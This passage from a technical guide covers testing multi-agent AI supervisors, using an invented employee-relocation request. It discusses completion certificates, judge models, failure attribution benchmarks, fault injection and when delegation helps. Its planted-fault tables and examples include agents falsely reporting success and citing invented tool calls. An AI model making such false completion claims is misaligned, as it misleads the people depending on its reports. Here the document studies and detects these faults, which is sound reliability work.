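- The **certificate** is the agent's request to stop. It identifies the task and includes fingerprints of the task description and the ledger. For each required answer, it gives the value, the supporting receipts and the calculation.

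For the Berlin request, the main part of a certificate might look like this:

| Required answer | Value | Receipt | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date of the new tax details | 1 March | Payroll, call 1 | None |
| Number of laptops ordered | 1 | IT, call 1 | Count the orders |
| Train booking reference | TR-4821 | Travel, call 1 | None |

A program, with no language model involved, then checks the certificate:

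1. It compares the fingerprints to confirm that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger.
2. It looks for missing answers, duplicates and extras that the contract forbids.
3. It finds each receipt and confirms that the call succeeded.
4. It checks that the receipt covers the right person, place and dates. A ticket for 2 March would fail here.
5. It confirms that the contract allows the calculation, repeats it and compares the result with the stated value.

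If any check fails, the run continues and the agent receives a code giving the reason. The faulty Berlin run would fail at step 2 because it has no booking reference. If the supervisor invented a reference and cited a call to travel that never happened, the certificate would fail at step 3.

**The first test** used 48 artificial data tasks of six kinds: looking up a value, adding up data, ranking items, comparing periods, joining records from different levels, and recognising that data are missing. Liu used 12 for development and 36 for the reported results. Each task had one correct version and eight faulty ones:

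| Fault | Equivalent in the Berlin case |
|---|---|
| Completion signal without the required answers | "All done", with no details |
| Evidence about something else | A colleague's train ticket |
| Error inside an apparently successful response | The travel system responds normally, but the message reads "no seats" |
| Wrong entity or date | A ticket for 2 March |
| Missing answer | No booking reference |
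| Altered value | IT ordered two laptops, but the certificate gives one |
| Invented receipt | A reference to a call that never happened |
| Repeated call although a better option exists | Asking again for a full train when a later one has seats |

The correct decision in all eight faulty versions is to continue.

| Check | Faulty cases accepted as complete (of 288) | Correct cases not accepted (of 36) |
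|---|---|---|
| Agent's own completion signal | 252 | 0 |
| Agent's check of its own work | 252 | 0 |
| Critic from an existing agent program | 252 | 0 |
| Judge model that reads the whole trace | 56 | 18 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score is weak evidence about unexpected errors, because Liu designed the faults to break the rules that the program checks. Removing one check at a time is more informative. Without the search for missing answers, the program accepted all 36 cases with missing answers, and without the repeated calculation it accepted all 36 altered values. Removing the receipt check made no difference, because other checks also caught the invented receipts.

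In the second test, the agent could continue working after a rejection. The main results cover 22 new tasks. Each run started either with the work complete or with a gap the agent could still fill, and Liu ran each case three times.

| Check | Stopped too early (of 66 unfinished starts) | Refused to stop (of 66 finished starts) | Completed with evidence (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 0 | 84 |
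| Same critic with one recovery attempt | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Judge model | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The strict check prevented false endings much more than it helped the agent finish. Assuming all 66 finished starts ended correctly, 31 of the 66 unfinished starts reached a supported answer, compared with 26 for the critic with a recovery attempt. The other 35 remained incomplete within the limit of four decisions and three extra tool calls, but none ended with an unsupported claim of success. The strict check used about 4,650 more tokens per run than that critic, at an added cost of less than a cent.

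The tests used a single agent, simulated tools and one old model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks asked the agent for information, whereas a supervisor often has to change something. A valid certificate shows that the trace supports the answer, but the contract may have left out a requirement, or someone may have cancelled a ticket after it was booked.

### Checklists, judge models and step limits

| Method | Ends a run too early if | Ends a run too late if |
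|---|---|---|
| Evidence-carrying termination | The contract leaves out a requirement | The contract demands evidence the tools can't supply |
| Checklist | The supervisor ticks items without proof | An item no longer applies |
| Judge model | The judge believes a confident summary | The judge doubts sound work |
| Fixed step limit | The limit is lower than the task needs | The limit is higher and nothing else ends the run |

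**A checklist** is more reliable if software ticks the items. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a tax system that keeps one list of open subtasks and another of completed subtasks with their validation results. If a result fails validation, the system retries the subtask up to a fixed number of times before marking the case as failed. For the Berlin request, software could tick "train" when the travel system returns a valid ticket. Such a list is easier to build than a certificate, but it would not reveal a wrong departure time in the final reply.

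**A judge model** needs access to the results of the work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with human experts on 50 runs by research agents, using Cohen's kappa to measure agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect). A judge that read only the transcript scored 0.53, and one that could also open the files and run the code scored 0.75. The second judge also had a more detailed scoring guide, so file access may not explain the whole difference. Both judges labelled types of failure, which is harder than deciding whether a task is complete.

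*ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used model-based checks to control a real supervisor, which assigns research tasks to other agents and does no searching itself. The software withholds the tool for writing the final report until there is a task to look for alternative answers and both an agent that worked on the question and a separate reviewer have confirmed the answer. On 830 difficult search questions, removing this check and two earlier ones lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 76.6%.

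However, the version without the checks used only 23% as many tokens as the full system. Taking the majority answer from three runs of that version gave 79.9% accuracy with 69% of the full system's tokens, so about half of the gain did not require the checks.

**A fixed limit** applies regardless of the state of the work. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) compared fixed limits of one and three rounds with a rule that stops a group of debating agents when fewer than 10% of their claims have changed. The agents checked 40 research hypotheses against published papers. With the three-round limit, 62.5% of runs continued after the evidence had settled. None did with the one-round limit or the stopping rule.

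Eze counts a stop as premature if it leaves more than 30% of the claims unresolved. The share of runs that stopped too early by this measure was 87.5% with one round, 85.0% with three rounds and 77.5% with the flexible rule. Two more rounds barely helped, probably because the evidence was missing. The flexible rule stopped after the first round in at least 36 of 40 runs because the simulated user never provided new information. The experiment shows that the rule can prevent wasted rounds, but not that it continues when more work would help.

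### When a strict check keeps a finished run going

The judge model in Liu's second test did not end 21 of 66 runs in which the work was already complete. Small error rates on individual entries can produce a similar failure rate for whole runs. If a check wrongly rejects each answer-key entry 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will keep 27% of finished runs with three entries from ending (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27).

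Suppose the key requires a ticket to "Berlin Hbf", but the travel system writes "Berlin Central Station". The check rejects the valid ticket, so the supervisor calls the travel system again, gets the same ticket and fails again. It might then buy a second ticket or cancel the first, in which case a check meant to prevent early stopping would damage finished work.

A developer can reduce this risk in several ways:

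- The check should name the entry that failed and the reason, and the supervisor should leave the other entries alone.
- If a second attempt brings no new evidence, the run should end with the status "unverified" and go to a person.
- The key should allow for slow steps. If a laptop order needs three days for approval, "awaiting approval" may have to count as finished for this run.

ArcticSwarm limits the wait to 300 seconds by default, after which the supervisor may answer even if the conditions are not met. That is reasonable for a search question. For a booking, the software should let the run end but keep the "unverified" status. Otherwise, the supervisor will report an unconfirmed booking as a success when the time runs out.

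A tester can measure both kinds of error by using Liu's paired starting points. In half the runs, all three Berlin subtasks are complete before the supervisor takes over, and in the other half one is missing. Some of the incomplete runs should include a specialist that falsely reports success, and some of the complete ones should include a harmless difference in wording or a delayed confirmation. The tester then compares the false-report rate, the missed-report rate and the number of calls after completion with and without the check. One rate alone can be misleading, since a check can avoid false reports by never letting a run end as complete, or avoid holding up finished runs by accepting everything.

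## Finding which decision caused a failed run

A check of the travel system shows that the train booking is missing, but not which decision caused this. The supervisor may have left the train out of its plan, planned it but stopped too soon, or called travel and misread the reply. Researchers use the term "attribution" for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. Attribution is harder than scoring a run because one error often causes several others, and sometimes only the later ones look wrong.

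### From a failed run to its cause

A tester can work through a failed run in four steps:

1. **Record the complete trace.** Log what each model received as well as what it wrote, including its prompt, the list of specialists, earlier messages, tool results and anything a filter or summary removed.
2. **Label the visible faults.** Compare the trace with the answer key and mark every missing call, leak, omission and false claim, including those that seem harmless.
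3. **Find the earliest decision whose correction would have saved the run.** Start from the entry in the key that failed and work backwards, asking at each decision what information it relied on and where that came from.
4. **Replay the run from that decision with the correction.** If it now succeeds, and replays with the original decision do not, the tester has good evidence of the cause.

Suppose the employee also wants payroll to refund the train fare, and the run goes like this:

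| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervisor | Tells travel to book a train for 2 March instead of 1 March |
| 2 | Travel | Books the ticket and reports its date and price |
| 3 | Supervisor | Overlooks the wrong date and asks payroll for the refund |
| 4 | Payroll | Rejects the refund because the ticket does not match the moving date |
| 5 | Supervisor | Tells the employee that payroll could not refund the fare |

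The first error message comes from payroll at step 4, but payroll and travel both worked correctly. The problem began at step 1, so a developer who started from the error message might waste a day on payroll's refund rules.

The first real mistake can also be irrelevant to the failure. In the original faulty run, the supervisor's first mistake was calling payroll a second time, and removing that call would still have left the train unbooked.

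Researchers disagree about which step to blame in a run like the one above. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) blames the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, which is step 1. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames the step where failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch the mistake and could still fix it, that is the step where the agent fails to do so. In this run, it would be step 3 if the supervisor is supposed to check confirmations and the ticket is exchangeable. *Diagnosing with Insights* blames the failure that best explains the bad outcome, which is often a late step such as the final answer.

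Recording both step 1 and step 3 makes sense, because correcting either one would have prevented the failure. But a tester who wants to compare methods or count causes across many runs needs to pick one definition first.

### Testing the cause by replay

Zhang and colleagues define the cause formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if

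Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0,

and the cause is the decisive mistake with the smallest t.

The definition keeps the steps before t unchanged and corrects step t and all later steps. Taken literally, this makes almost any early mistake decisive. If a tester removes the pointless payroll call and also corrects every later action, the supervisor books the train, and the payroll call appears to have caused the failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version, in which the system itself continues the run after the correction.

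Even then, a single replay might succeed by luck. The tester therefore needs a comparison group that keeps the original decision and reruns only what follows. Here are some invented results for the original faulty run, with 20 replays in each cell:

| Decision | Successes with the original decision | Successes with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2: call payroll again | 5 | 6 |
| Step 3: leave the moving date out of IT's instruction | 6 | 6 |
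| Step 4: finish without calling travel | 0 | 19 |

Only the correction at step 4 makes a clear difference. The other rows show that the supervisor sometimes includes the train on a rerun, so a single successful replay from step 2 would have been misleading. If the supervisor wrote a plan before step 1 that omits the train, the tester should also correct the plan and replay from there, because that earlier omission could have caused the failure.

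Some practical points affect whether the result means anything:

- The payroll, IT and travel systems must return to their state just before the decision. With real bookings, this requires simulated systems.
- The correction should be as small as possible. If the tester changes "2 March" to "1 March" and also adds a reminder about the refund, the replay tests both changes.
- A run can have two independent causes. If the supervisor skips the train and also orders the laptop for Paris, neither correction alone saves the run, so the tester should measure success separately for each entry in the key.

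### What the MAST labels can tell a tester

For step 2 of the procedure, many researchers take their labels from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Sebin and colleagues also applied to IBM's traces. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived MAST in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by closely analyzing 150 traces with the help of six expert annotators. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the work. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

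The paper's latest version covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Three of its types correspond closely to failures of a supervisor:

| MAST type | Share of labelled failures | Closest supervisor failure |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 15.7% | Repeated call |
| Unaware of stopping conditions | 12.4% | Late termination |
| Premature termination | 6.2% | Premature termination |

These figures are shares of the failures found, so 15.7% is not the proportion of runs in which a supervisor repeats a call. A system that rarely fails could have the same shares as one that fails constantly. The shares also depend on which systems the researchers included, and only a few of the seven frameworks have a supervisor that chooses specialists freely.

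The architecture can rule out some types of failure. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, step repetition, conversation resets and lost conversation history require a shared process, so they do not occur among agents that each hold their own context. A company that wants to know how often its supervisor stops early has to count early stops in its own runs.

The labels are still useful for telling similar symptoms apart. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) notes that an agent "stuck in a loop" could be showing either step repetition or a conversation reset, which have different causes. But MAST's data record which types of failure a trace contains, not the step where each began, so testing whether a tool can find that step requires a different kind of dataset.

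### How well models find the agent and the step

Zhang and colleagues built the first such dataset, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated most of these systems, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The rest of the runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with an orchestrator and specialists, and can exceed 100 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussing them.

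GPT-4o then tried to find the same agent and step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. These are the results when it also knew the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
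|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Halving | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

Reading everything helped the model name the agent but not the step. On the generated systems, it found the step less often than random guessing would. Averaged over tests with and without the correct answer, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. In runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the step.

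The errors partly cancelled out across many runs. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures. A tester with 50 failed runs can therefore learn something from the totals even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

**Missing inputs explain some of the errors.** Who&When records what agents wrote but not everything they read. If IT orders a laptop for the wrong week, a log without IT's input doesn't show whether the supervisor left out the date or IT ignored it. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from the outputs alone.

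Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from Magentic-One, the team-building system Captain-Agent, and SWE-Agent, a single programming agent. It includes the agents' inputs, the system's configuration (which Chen and colleagues call metadata) and software for replaying each run. An investigating agent that could look up any part of the trace did much better with this information:

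| What the investigator could read | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the configuration | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Letting the investigator test its suspicions by replay helped less than giving it a complete log. Replay raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs, and agent accuracy only from 65.9% to 66.7%. These results assume that the investigator knows the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the investigator found the failing step with replay in 27.6% of runs.

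In Magentic-One, the investigator had the most trouble finding early errors, which matter most for a supervisor. It located 8% of the errors in the first third of the run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Most of Magentic-One's failures began early, and Chen and colleagues link them to the orchestrator's initial planning and routing. An early mistake such as a bad task split may show no effect until a specialist fails much later. Across the three systems, the orchestrator or planner caused 18% to 29% of the failures.

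Imperfect labels also limit these scores. Before discussion, the annotators' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did.

Newer models are better at this, but still wrong more often than right. Jin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on both benchmarks, along with their own method, ReCast:

| Correct step | Who&When, generated systems | Who&When, Magentic-One | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
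|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% | 12.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log | 27.4% | 18.4% | 14.9% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% | 29.4% | 15.9% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 27.0% |

ReCast runs the trace through an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, but doesn't ask it which step caused the failure. Instead, a small network ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the cause, based on the model's internal activations. The network was trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. ReCast scored highest on each benchmark of the methods Jin and colleagues compared. On TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, though, Chen and colleagues' replay method had reached 33.0%. The two studies prepared the traces differently, so these scores don't show which method is better.

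A ranking is also useful when the top choice is wrong. On the Captain-Agent runs, ReCast's five top-ranked steps included the labelled one 78% of the time, so a person can start by reading those.

The method did far better when it was trained on other runs from the same benchmark it was tested on, finding the right step in 91.4% of runs on Who&When Pro and 84.1% on AFTraj-2K. Part of the difference is that Who&When Pro is easier, since a random guess is right 25.7% of the time. Still, a company that has labelled hundreds of its own failures may get much better results from a trained tool than the first two benchmarks suggest.

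### Checking a trace against rules

*Diagnosing with Insights* replaces the open question "what went wrong?", which leaves a model to decide what counts as a fault, with ten narrower questions, each tied to a rule. Its tool first converts the trace into a graph that records each step's purpose and action, and any sign that the agent considers the task finished. It then checks every rule and keeps all the violations it finds. Finally, a model chooses the violation that best explains the failure.

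One rule requires every action's tool, inputs and effect to match the purpose stated in the step before. A language model judges whether they match, and the software handles the rest.

Two other rules cover premature termination and late termination, which the paper calls "termination miss". To apply them to the Berlin request, let R be the set of required subtasks, D(t) the subtasks completed by step t, and T the last step. The tester could then write:

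- **Premature termination:** the supervisor chooses to finish at step T, and some subtask in R is not in D(T).
- **Late termination:** at some step t before T, D(t) already contains all of R, and the supervisor then does something other than write its final answer.

In the original faulty run, R is {tax details, laptop, train} and D(4) is {tax details, laptop}. The first condition is true and the second is false. The company's own records can supply D(t), so these two rules may not need a language model.

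In the main test, the researchers planted a fault in each of 303 runs that had originally succeeded. The tool found the faulty step in 28% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, while the same models without the rules found it in at most 18%. It named the right type of failure in 42% to 46% of runs, although a run counted as correct if any of the types it named was right. The test also favours the tool, because the planted faults came from the same ten types as its rules.

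On Who&When, the tool's advantage depended on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the tool found 24% to 26% of the faulty steps in the Magentic-One runs, compared with 16% to 17% when the model read one step at a time. With GPT-5.1, the two methods were about equal. The researchers attribute this partly to the labels, which generally mark the first mistake, while their tool often flagged a later step in the same chain of errors.

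The tool's highest score on Who&When is 77.8%, which counts an answer as correct if it is within three steps of the true one. That score is for the generated systems, where this seven-step window covers most or all of a run.

Checking each rule separately takes time. A 4-step trace needed 7 model calls and about 25 seconds, and a 120-step trace needed 242 calls and more than 12 minutes. The rule for repeated steps was the slowest because it compares many pairs of segments.

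### Tracing an error through a dependency graph

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *AgentEval*, separate causes from consequences by using the dependencies between steps:

1. Arrange the steps so that each one comes after the steps it depends on.
2. Have a judge model score each step from 1 to 5, given the outputs it depended on.
3. If a step scores below the threshold, look at the steps it depends on. If any of them also failed, mark the error as inherited from the one with the lowest score. Otherwise, mark the step as a root cause.

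With invented scores and a threshold of 3, the refund run might look like this:

| Step | Depends on | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction to book for 2 March | Request | 1 | Root cause |
| 2. Booking for 2 March | 1 | 5 | Sound |
| 3. Refund request despite the wrong date | 2 | 2 | Root cause |
| 4. Rejection by payroll | 3 | 5 | Sound |
| 5. Final reply that omits the wrong date | 3, 4 | 2 | Inherited from step 3 |

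The procedure finds two root causes, steps 1 and 3, because in step 2 the travel agent did exactly what the supervisor asked. The judge scores each later step against the input it received, so step 2 passes and the error in step 3 isn't traced back to step 1. The supervisor could still see its own instruction at step 3, so the tester could also draw an arrow from step 1 to step 3. Step 3 would then count as an inherited error, so the result depends on how carefully the tester draws the graph.

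Guo and colleagues tested the method on agents for customer service, data analysis and document processing. On 150 cases labelled by experts, it detected 89% of the failed steps and identified 72% of the root causes. Without the graph, the same judge detected 67% of the failed steps and identified 38% of the root causes. The experts agreed with one another on the root cause in 81% of cases. Across all 450 test cases, 63% of the failed steps had inherited their error from an earlier step, so a tester who treated every failed step as a separate problem would have counted far more problems than there were.

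The 72% can't be compared with the Who&When scores because these runs averaged only four to six steps and mostly followed a fixed sequence. Accuracy fell to 58% on traces with loops or other structures that did not fit the graph. A supervisor that often retries or changes its plan would produce more of these traces. The agents and the judge also ran on models that are now old.

Guo and colleagues also tried a form of replay. In 30 failed runs, they replaced the output of the supposed root cause with a correct one and scored the later steps again. The correction confirmed the diagnosis in 26 runs and raised later scores by an average of 2.3 points. Some of that gain may come from the judge reacting to the better input, and a higher score doesn't prove that the whole run would have succeeded.

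To find missing calls, AgentEval can also compare the trace with an expected graph, which the tester can build from the answer key.

### Planting a known fault

All of these methods start from a failure with an unknown cause. In fault injection, the tester instead adds one known error to a run that would otherwise succeed and observes what follows. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) recommends this approach for faults that are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

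Planting errors in a run can test an attribution tool as well as the supervisor, because the tester knows where the error is. It also produces training data cheaply. *Aegis* used a language model to plant errors in successful runs and generated 9,533 traces labelled with the faulty agent and type of error. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a tool that finds them still needs testing on real failures.

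**Which faults the model recovered from.** In OrchestraBench's second experiment, Chen and colleagues planted five kinds of fault in a chain of calculations in which each stage used the result of the previous one. They then presented the same calculations as a loan application that passes from an intake officer to an approval manager. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran each fault 30 times in each version:

| Planted fault | Correct final result, arithmetic | Correct final result, loan |
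|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains wrong information | 0% | 0% |
| Two agents return conflicting results | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

The model did the arithmetic itself when the tool failed, and sometimes guessed the intended operation when the instruction was ambiguous. The rise from 30% to 40% is a difference of only three runs and could be chance, but the fall from 100% to 70% for tool faults is a difference of nine runs and shows that recovery depends on the setting. Recovery would probably be lower still in a company assistant, because a supervisor can't book a train without a working tool.

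The model never recovered from the last three faults, and trying again did not help. Two other Claude models showed almost the same pattern, except that Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting results in 10% of runs.

**How far an error spread.** The third experiment varied the length of the chain and measured the cascade radius, the number of later stages that one planted error corrupts. Tool faults had a radius of 0 at every length. For the other four faults, the average grew steadily:

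| Stages in the chain | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cascade radius | 0.93 | 1.85 | 2.80 | 3.63 | 4.67 |

**Much of this follows from the design**, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. Every stage needs the previous stage's number, so a wrong number that nobody corrects spoils everything after it. In a chain of d stages, d − 2 stages come after the planted fault, and the three hidden faults corrupted exactly that many. The average radius for each fault is therefore close to

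(1 − share of runs that recover) × (d − 2).

With seven stages, the three hidden faults each have a radius of 5 and the ambiguous instruction has a radius of 3.7, for an average of about 4.7. The radius grows with chain length because longer chains have more stages to corrupt, not because errors spread more easily in them. The ambiguous instruction corrupted 63% to 74% of the later stages at every chain length, with no upward trend.

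Retries failed for a similar reason. The fault was still in the prompt on the second attempt, so the model worked from the same bad input. This setup fairly represents a supervisor that resends an instruction with a wrong date, but not one that first asks the employee to confirm the date.

We learn more about the model from the recoveries, which the design did not force, and from a further test in which the model was allowed to correct the error. In that test, it recovered from 67% of the ambiguous and hidden faults when it also received the correct value from the earlier stage, but from 8% without that value, so permission to fix mistakes was of little use unless the model had something reliable to compare its input with.

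Both experiments used one model that played every stage, with the faults written into its prompts. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested real multi-agent systems and a wider range of faults. It introduced 15 types of fault, eight within an agent and seven between agents, by changing prompts, rewriting replies or rerouting messages. Its three systems (MetaGPT, Table-Critic and CAMEL) have different structures, so the study can compare how structure affects reliability. According to OrchestraBench, MAS-FIRE does not measure how many stages an error reaches. A tester can introduce faults with MAS-FIRE's methods and measure how far the errors spread with OrchestraBench's cascade radius.

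### Fault injection for the company assistant

For the Berlin request with the fare refund, useful faults include:

| Planted fault | Who could notice it |
|---|---|
| Travel's reply gives the fare as €250 instead of €150 | Payroll, if it can open the ticket |
| The software deletes the moving date from IT's instruction | IT, by asking for the date |
| The booking tool returns an error | Travel or the supervisor |
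| The software sends the laptop order to legal | Legal, by refusing the work |
| Travel reports success without booking anything | A completion check that reads the travel system |

The tester should plant one fault per run and repeat each run without the fault, since the supervisor may fail for some other reason. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can alter model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. The tool saves matching traces of the normal and altered runs, but users still have to compare them.

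If the wrong fare passes into the supervisor's refund instruction, then payroll's payment and then the reply to the employee, the cascade radius is 3. If payroll instead opens the ticket, pays €150 and reports the correction, only the refund instruction is wrong and the radius is 1. If payroll has no access to the ticket, no agent after travel can detect the error, and a radius of 3 reflects the permissions rather than poor judgement by the supervisor or payroll. The tester should therefore record which agents had the information to catch each fault, and run the test with and without that information.

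## Choosing a repair

Once a tester knows which decision caused a failure, the developer can try to improve that decision or change the system so that the supervisor no longer makes it. The most drastic change is to remove the supervisor and give one agent all the tools. This is worth testing early because it removes handoff instructions as a source of error.

### Does the work need a supervisor?

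*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on small sets of unrelated facts, such as the release years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In the other two, a supervisor without web access wrote an instruction for each item, and another copy of the same model searched. One of these setups required the supervisor to delegate, and the other also let it answer from memory. Each set of questions had one part about facts from before the models' training cutoff and one about newer facts.

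| Average accuracy | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web access | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Supervisor that may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Supervisor that must delegate | 77% | 66% |

Across 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, the supervisor that had to delegate did worse than the single agent in 21 and better in 10. The delegating systems had enough searches available. For five books, the single agent could make 10 searches, while the supervisor could start 10 helpers, each of which could make two.

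Some errors arose because supervisors added details from memory to their instructions. When GPT-5 had to delegate, it often told the helper what kind of work a title was. These additions were correct 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for newer ones. One question was about Abby Jimenez's 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, but GPT-5 told its helper to find the release year of a Lord Huron song with the same title. The helper correctly gave the song's year, 2015. Rewriting the helper's prompt would not fix this error, because the helper did what the supervisor asked.

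Supervisors also lacked information about failed searches. When a website blocked access, single agents answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% for supervisors that had to delegate. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another site, but a supervisor sees only the helper's final message and may send the next helper to the same blocked page.

The obvious repair is to tell helpers to report blocked pages. On questions about recent economic growth, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35% to 44% when it had to delegate, still far below the single agent's 89%. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, from 73% to 64%. A prompt change is easy to try, but a developer needs to test each model before and after making it.

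The study shows the drawbacks of delegation more clearly than its possible benefits, because a handful of facts probably doesn't fill a model's context, and keeping contexts short is one of the main reasons to delegate. The losses also varied widely across the four models, all from 2025. GPT-5 lost the most on newer facts, while the small model Qwen3-30B did better with required delegation in six of its eight conditions.

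**Some tasks benefit greatly from a supervisor.** Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks. (This is a different team from the one behind the Korean health-checkup system.) The prompts, tools and total computing budget stayed the same. These are the average success rates for the single agent and for the team with a supervisor:

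| Task | Single agent | With a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |

The financial questions split into separate lines of research, so one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent crafted a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting. The supervisor assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although only the crafting was necessary.

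Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb: if a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time, more agents are unlikely to help. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at P ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The threshold is less exact than it looks, because the 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. With the second number unchanged, the zero point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

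The rule still predicted the effect of adding agents in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The rule seems more useful as a warning against a supervisor than as a reason to add one. In the table, the supervisor lowered the average on all three benchmarks where the single agent scored above 45%, but clearly raised it on only one of the three where the single agent scored below that.

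The budget was also fixed, so each agent in a team had less of it for its own work, and a company willing to pay more might see larger gains. The losses also don't prove that large teams must fail. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes agents that have no assigned jobs and share their findings in a common datastore. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, performance kept rising up to 128 agents. Adding an agent that failed at every step to seven working ones didn't change their score of 19.4%. This design suits a search for information, where any agent can pick up the work, better than it suits the Berlin request, where only payroll may change the tax details.

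Permissions are often the best reason to keep a supervisor, because a single agent that changes tax records, orders equipment and books travel needs access to all three systems. Separate specialists can also work at the same time, belong to different departments or keep long documents out of each other's contexts. If none of this applies, the developer should run the test requests with one agent that has all the tools, and keep the supervisor only if it gets better results at a cost the company accepts.

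### Fixed rules for decisions that follow from the state

Some decisions need no judgement. If the travel system shows no ticket, the train subtask is unfinished, and asking a model whether it's finished only adds a chance of error. A developer can handle such decisions with a state machine, which is a fixed list of situations and the actions allowed in each. For the Berlin request with the fare refund, part of it might look like this:

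| Current state | Rule |
|---|---|
| A required subtask has no result and doesn't depend on another | Call its specialist. |
| Travel has not returned the fare | Do not ask payroll for the refund. |
| Payroll has confirmed the tax change, and the record is unchanged | Do not send the same instruction again. |
| The company's systems confirm every required subtask | Write the final answer. |

These rules take almost no compute to run, and a tester can check each one separately. They address missing calls, repeated calls, wrong order and both kinds of stopping error. But a model still has to decide which subtasks the employee's message requires. If it overlooks the train, the state machine will end the run without one, even if every rule works correctly.

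Rules are also unreliable when the information they use is unreliable, as IBM's keyword rules and the misleading flags in OrchestraBench showed. A rule based on a ticket in the travel system is safer than one based on the word "book" in a message. Someone has to update the rules whenever the company adds a specialist or changes a procedure, so rules work best for frequent, stable requests.

### Rules for the obvious choices and a trained model for the rest

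*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) combines three fixed rules with a small trained model. Its system, HALO, turns a plain-language request into a formal planning problem, which conventional software then tries to solve. When something goes wrong, a supervisor chooses one of 21 agents to repair the formal problem or the plan. Some of these agents are ordinary programs that run without a language model.

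HALO makes each choice in two stages:

1. If there is no formal problem yet, a rule calls the agent that drafts one. If the problem contains a syntax error, a rule calls the syntax agent. If a checking program accepts the plan, a rule ends the run.
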